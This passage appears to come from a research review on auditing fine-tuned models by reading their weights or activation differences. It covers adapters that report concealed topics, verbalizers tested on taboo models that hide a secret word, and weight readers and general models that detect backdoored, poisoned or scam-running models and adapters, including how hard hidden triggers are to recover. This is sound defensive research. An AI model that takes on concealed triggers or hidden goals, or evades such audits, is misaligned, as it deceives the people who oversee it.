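| Model | 20 questions | 20 questions with the code | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

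For the three larger models, the adapter did about as well as a questioner who already knew the code. An agent that could ask both the original and the fine-tuned model 20 questions of its own did worse than the fixed list of questions.

The adapter could not have inferred the topic from the input, as can happen with descriptions of activations, because all 100 test models received the same question. Any differences between the answers had to come from the weights.

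It is less clear whether the adapter reads the weights directly. The combined model produces activations as it processes the question, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter mainly interprets the weights or these activations. For example, the adapter might partly switch on the concealed behaviour, so that the model names whatever it has become more likely to talk about.

The failure to find triggers fits this possibility. When Goel and colleagues trained new adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, the adapters got none of the 100 codes right for any of the five models. The researchers speculate that the task is like reading a program that prints "yes" if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. The possible outputs are easy to see, but finding an input that produces "yes" is hard. An auditor would learn what a model conceals but not what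 triggers it, and so could not confirm the report by eliciting the behaviour.

The adapter still worked well after some changes to the test. When the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, it scored 4.66, or 4.58 if the character could appear anywhere in the message. It also handled larger LoRA changes than those it was trained on. When fine-tuning had changed all the weights, it scored 4.58 on Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 on Qwen3-4B. The adapter missed behaviour that the Qwen models had learned, since asking them 20 questions with the code still gave a score of 4.53.

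A second experiment used news headlines. Each of 8,860 versions of the model was trained on 100 short stories that spread the content of one headline over several sentences without stating it, and the adapter had to produce the headline. The adapter scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B, while asking the fine-tuned model for a news story and having another model summarize it scored 3.65 and 4.11. Because the fine-tuned model's story contains most of the answer, this is a weaker test of reading concealed changes.

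The adapters did not transfer between the two experiments. The one trained on topics scored 1.25 and 1.08 on headlines, and the one trained on headlines scored 1.22 and 1.16 on topics, where 1 is the lowest possible score. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small and uniform training data. More examples did help within one task, raising Qwen3-4B's score on topics from 3.24 with 72 training examples to 4.78 with all 4,660. More varied training data also improved the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues.

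Variety may be harder to supply for weights, though. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many things at once, and the experimenter's label describes only the intended change. Even the topic models learned from answers written by GPT-4o mini, so they may have picked up some of its style, which the label omits. Training an adapter to give only the planted answer doesn't teach it to report these other changes.

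### Differences between activations

A less direct route needs no labelled fine-tunes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* describes running the original model and its fine-tuned descendant on the same text $x$, and subtracting one activation from the other at the same position $p$:

$$\Delta_p(x) = h_p(x;\theta_{\text{ft}}) - h_p(x;\theta_{\text{orig}}).$$

The verbalizer of a natural language autoencoder for the original model then describes the difference. Its round-trip training used only the original model's activations, so nobody had to describe any fine-tuned model. Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to unsupervised translation of a change in weights.

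A difference between two activations is an unusual input for a verbalizer, because subtraction removes the large component that all the activations share. The researchers therefore first tested whether a verbalizer's descriptions reflect arithmetic on activations, using analogies such as king − man + woman, where the fourth word is "queen". Over about 30,000 combinations, descriptions of the resulting vector named the fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. To check whether the verbalizer was just naming a word related to one of the added words, the researchers kept only the analogies in which the third word's activation alone never produced the answer. The rate was still 77% to 82%.

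The next experiment used taboo models, each trained to conceal a secret word, with 20 for each of four original models. The user's prompts were neutral requests, such as asking for a bedtime story. For most of the taboo models, descriptions of the differences included the secret word for at least one position. The best positions were before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers around it.

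An activation in these models depends only on the text up to its own position. The differences at those early positions are therefore the same for every user prompt, and for a fixed system prompt they depend only on the two sets of weights. If a description of these differences names the secret word, the word cannot have been inferred from the conversation. This partly answers the objection that activations reveal only what a particular input brings out. But the taboo models conceal their word all the time, whereas a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, like those Goel and colleagues trained, might leave little trace in the activations on a neutral system prompt.

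The descriptions also mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for nearly every taboo model, so success on those two words is weak evidence that the method works. An auditor who didn't compare several fine-tunes might report these words as discoveries.

Broader changes were harder to recover. The test used three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned on one topic: risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave more generally. An agent tried to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from each tool's output and received a grade from 1 to 5. The table gives the average grade across the three models.

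| Tool | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.67 |
| No internal access, up to five questions to both models | 1.80 |

The Activation Difference Lens also works on activation differences, but it combines several simpler techniques, including steering, and needs no training. The autoencoder did worse partly because its descriptions usually opened with a label such as "Blog-style article tone" and mentioned finance only in passing, so the agent took the recurring label for the main finding. The warm start had taught the verbalizer to write this way.

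Further training helped, but it required labels. The researchers continued the reinforcement learning on activation differences and gave a bonus to descriptions that named the known secret word. For seven taboo models that it had not trained on, the Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer then mentioned the right word in 35.8% of descriptions, up from 9.2%. It still rarely mentioned the other models' words, so it had not simply learned to name more nouns. For Gemma-3-12B, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

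The method also requires a model closely related to the original. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, which changed it so much that the original autoencoder was useless for it.

### A reader trained on raw weights

Both methods described so far describe a change from a known model. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to read all the weights of an unfamiliar network. The networks are one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights. A learned projection turns each row of a weight matrix into one input token, tagged with the matrix it came from. New networks appear throughout training, so the language model cannot memorize any of them.

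The first experiment tested whether the reader could use a target's weights at all, by having it calculate the target's output. When this required multiplying a vector by a matrix, accuracy stayed at chance, about 10%, for about 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%.

When the reader had to simulate a whole feed-forward block in one pass, its accuracy stopped improving at 45%. Because a block of this kind adds its update to the incoming vector, a classifier that sees only that vector is right 45.1% of the time. The reader had learned to ignore the weights. Without that comparison, 45% on a task with ten possible answers would have looked like partial success.

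Kabra and colleagues then split the work between the reader, which performs one matrix multiplication at a time in five passes, and ordinary code, which does everything in between. This reached 99.0% on new targets, but the code handles how the pieces fit together, which is much of what we would want a reader to understand.

For audits, Kabra and colleagues trained a separate reader on 17 questions with short answers, such as whether the target has dead neurons. Its training targets had ten kinds of deliberate defect but no backdoors. They then combined its answers to 13 of the questions into a suspicion score for each of 100 new networks, half of which had a backdoor. The table gives the score's AUC for four kinds of backdoor, next to that of a hand-made formula for detecting an unusually strong attention pathway.

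| Backdoor | Formula | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Same, trained to look normal to such formulas | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger at the last position, mostly bypassing attention | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Trigger at the first position, trained 50 times more weakly | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The formula is slightly better on the backdoor it suits and useless on two of the others, whereas the reader is moderately good on all four. This gives the reader an advantage when nobody knows what kind of backdoor to expect, but its false alarms would still be a problem. In a separate test with only the first kind of backdoor, the reader caught 94% of the affected networks and flagged 20% of the clean ones. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged networks would actually have one.

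The reader seems to rely on fairly simple statistics of the weights. A linear probe on its early layers separated clean from backdoored networks with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 at the end. Starting from the reader that could simulate networks lowered the overall detection AUC from 0.81 to 0.73, so the ability to compute with weights did not transfer to detecting backdoors. Because its answers come from a short fixed list, the system is closer to a detector than a translator. It can indicate that a network is unusual, but not what the backdoor does.

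### Showing weights to a general-purpose model

Some language models can read small networks without being trained to do so. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarizes experiments in which Takehi and colleagues, at MIT, printed out the weights of small networks and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about them. Astra named the game each of four networks had learned to play, without tools or a list of candidates. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated this with Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and both named the right game in all 12 attempts. Both did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, so the models had not simply guessed from the size of the network.

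However, much of the answer is in the first layer. Each input to these networks stands for one cell of a 10 by 10 board and one kind of object, such as the player or an obstacle, and the prompt explains this. If an object never appears in a cell, training doesn't adjust the weights for that input, so they stay small. A plot of the weights' sizes therefore shows where objects appear on the board, including the row where the paddle moves in Breakout, and a person can read it too.

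To test whether Astra could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing. Astra named this game in all three runs, but wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. An earlier network for the same game had learned to use only six of the nine holes, and Astra identified exactly those six. In another game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. Astra described the movement almost perfectly, but missed that the ship fires the bullets and called the game Frogger every time. In one of three runs on the third game, Astra correctly inferred that "up" and "down" fire shots, because both actions had strong weights but the player never left its row.

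Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, removed the labels that make the games easy to read. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights of image classifiers as text, with no tools and no names for the outputs. The classifiers had about 125,000 weights.

Opus was good at local calculations. For example, it correctly inferred that one network had stopped after about three training steps. It based this on a running average that starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each step, so values near $0.9^3\approx0.73$ suggest three steps.

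Opus was much less reliable at identifying what the images showed. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a common collection of small photographs of vehicles and animals, it named the collection with at least 90% confidence. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, moving the four vehicle classes from their usual positions. Opus still found that these four belonged together, but it interpreted the classes as if they were in the standard order, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. For example, it identified the outputs for cars and trucks as deer and horses.

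In the original order, Opus had explained the difficulty: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which." This is the ambiguity of unpaired translation, since several assignments of names fit the similarities between outputs equally well. Opus chose among them by remembering the usual order.

Unfamiliar data led to stranger errors. One network sorted satellite pictures into six types of land with 99.57% accuracy. Opus correctly found a feature for dark green that favoured one output, but concluded that the output meant "frog" when it meant trees. Opus also mistook fast-food classifiers for CIFAR-10 classifiers, and a classifier of Japanese characters for a classifier of handwritten digits.

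The weights affected these answers, since the same prompt produced photographs for one network and grayscale strokes for another. But Ahmed ran most conditions only once. Following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may also be impossible for any reader, so the experiment does not show what Opus could do with a calculator.

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could audit models for poisoning. They trained small language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some of them to write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra could open the files of a clean and a poisoned model but could not run any code. It picked the poisoned one in all ten runs when the two had been trained separately. When the poison came from a little extra training at the end, it was right in seven of ten runs. Random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time.

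Even the ten correct verdicts rested on a misunderstanding. Astra noticed that the embeddings of some very rare tokens had been trained in one model but not in the other, and concluded that these tokens were the trigger. Those embeddings had probably been trained on the gibberish, which contained tokens from the whole vocabulary.

In a harder version, Astra compared two LoRA adapters and picked the malicious one, which lied or ran a scam, in 23 of 32 cases. Random guessing would do this well only about 1% of the time if the cases were independent, but they were not, because they reused the same four adapters. With backdoored adapters, Astra did no better than guessing, and none of 64 runs found the keyword or the behaviour. Goel and colleagues' adapters found the behaviour, but their method used thousands of labelled examples and involved running the model.

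### Writing weights and reading them back

Translation can also start from text. Given the rules and source code of Breakout, Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays it, in one reply and without tools. In the three attempts by Goworek and colleagues, the networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Takehi and colleagues' comparison network, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 25, but this is probably a weak baseline, because other researchers have reported far higher scores with better settings. Astra also wrote equally good networks for a mirrored and an upside-down Breakout, on which its network for the standard game scored almost nothing, so it did not copy a network it had seen.

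These networks are programs. In Astra's Breakout network, the first layer uses two units for the ball's direction and four to calculate where it will come down, allowing for bounces off the walls. The second layer steers the paddle to that spot. About 4% of the weights are nonzero, and the large ones switch units fully on or off. In a network trained by reinforcement learning, nearly all the weights are nonzero, with a typical size of 0.08.

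Goworek and colleagues then had Astra and Opus 5.5 translate the network back into Python. Each model worked alone and was told not to run the network. Both resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 board positions tested.

This is a round trip from text to weights and back to text. Its result is easier to check than that of a natural language autoencoder, because one can run the program and compare its moves with the network's. The order of the units doesn't matter, because the comparison involves only behaviour. The models also decompiled two bad networks, which scored 14 and 1, and reproduced the networks' mistakes in every position. This suggests that they read the weights rather than guessing a sensible Breakout strategy. Goworek and colleagues used the comparison only as a test, not for training.

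The success depends on the networks containing a program. Goworek and colleagues decompiled only networks that language models had written, and a trained network may have no short program to recover. Tracr, an earlier tool, compiles programs into the weights of a transformer so that researchers can test interpretability methods on networks whose workings they know. Networks written by language models could serve the same purpose, but methods that work on either kind may not work on trained networks.

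Astra, a very capable language model, had to write a classifier for handwritten digits without seeing any images. It designed detectors for strokes, loops and bars, and its networks classified 50% of images correctly on average. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82% accuracy, and a trained network of the same size reaches 97%. The description Astra wrote from its general knowledge of digits apparently leaves out much of what the trained network has learned.

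Weight edits are harder to interpret than complete networks. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Takehi and colleagues gave Astra a network that drove a simulated car into a ramp, where it stalled. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in one reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 trials. As Ahmed points out, an edit that improves a score may come from searching over weights rather than understanding them, though a single reply leaves little room for search. Astra's edits also raised a small language model's score on math problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Goworek and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes this gain to stopping the model from repeating itself, not to better math.

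*Program-as-Weights* (2026) describes a system for tasks that are hard to program, such as picking out the important lines in a log file. A 4-billion-parameter language model compiles a written specification into a compact set of neural parameters, which a 0.6-billion-parameter model then uses to do the task. The specification would be a fair starting description of the compiled version because it describes what the system should do, but it would not reveal where the compiled version departs from it, which is what an auditor would want to find out.
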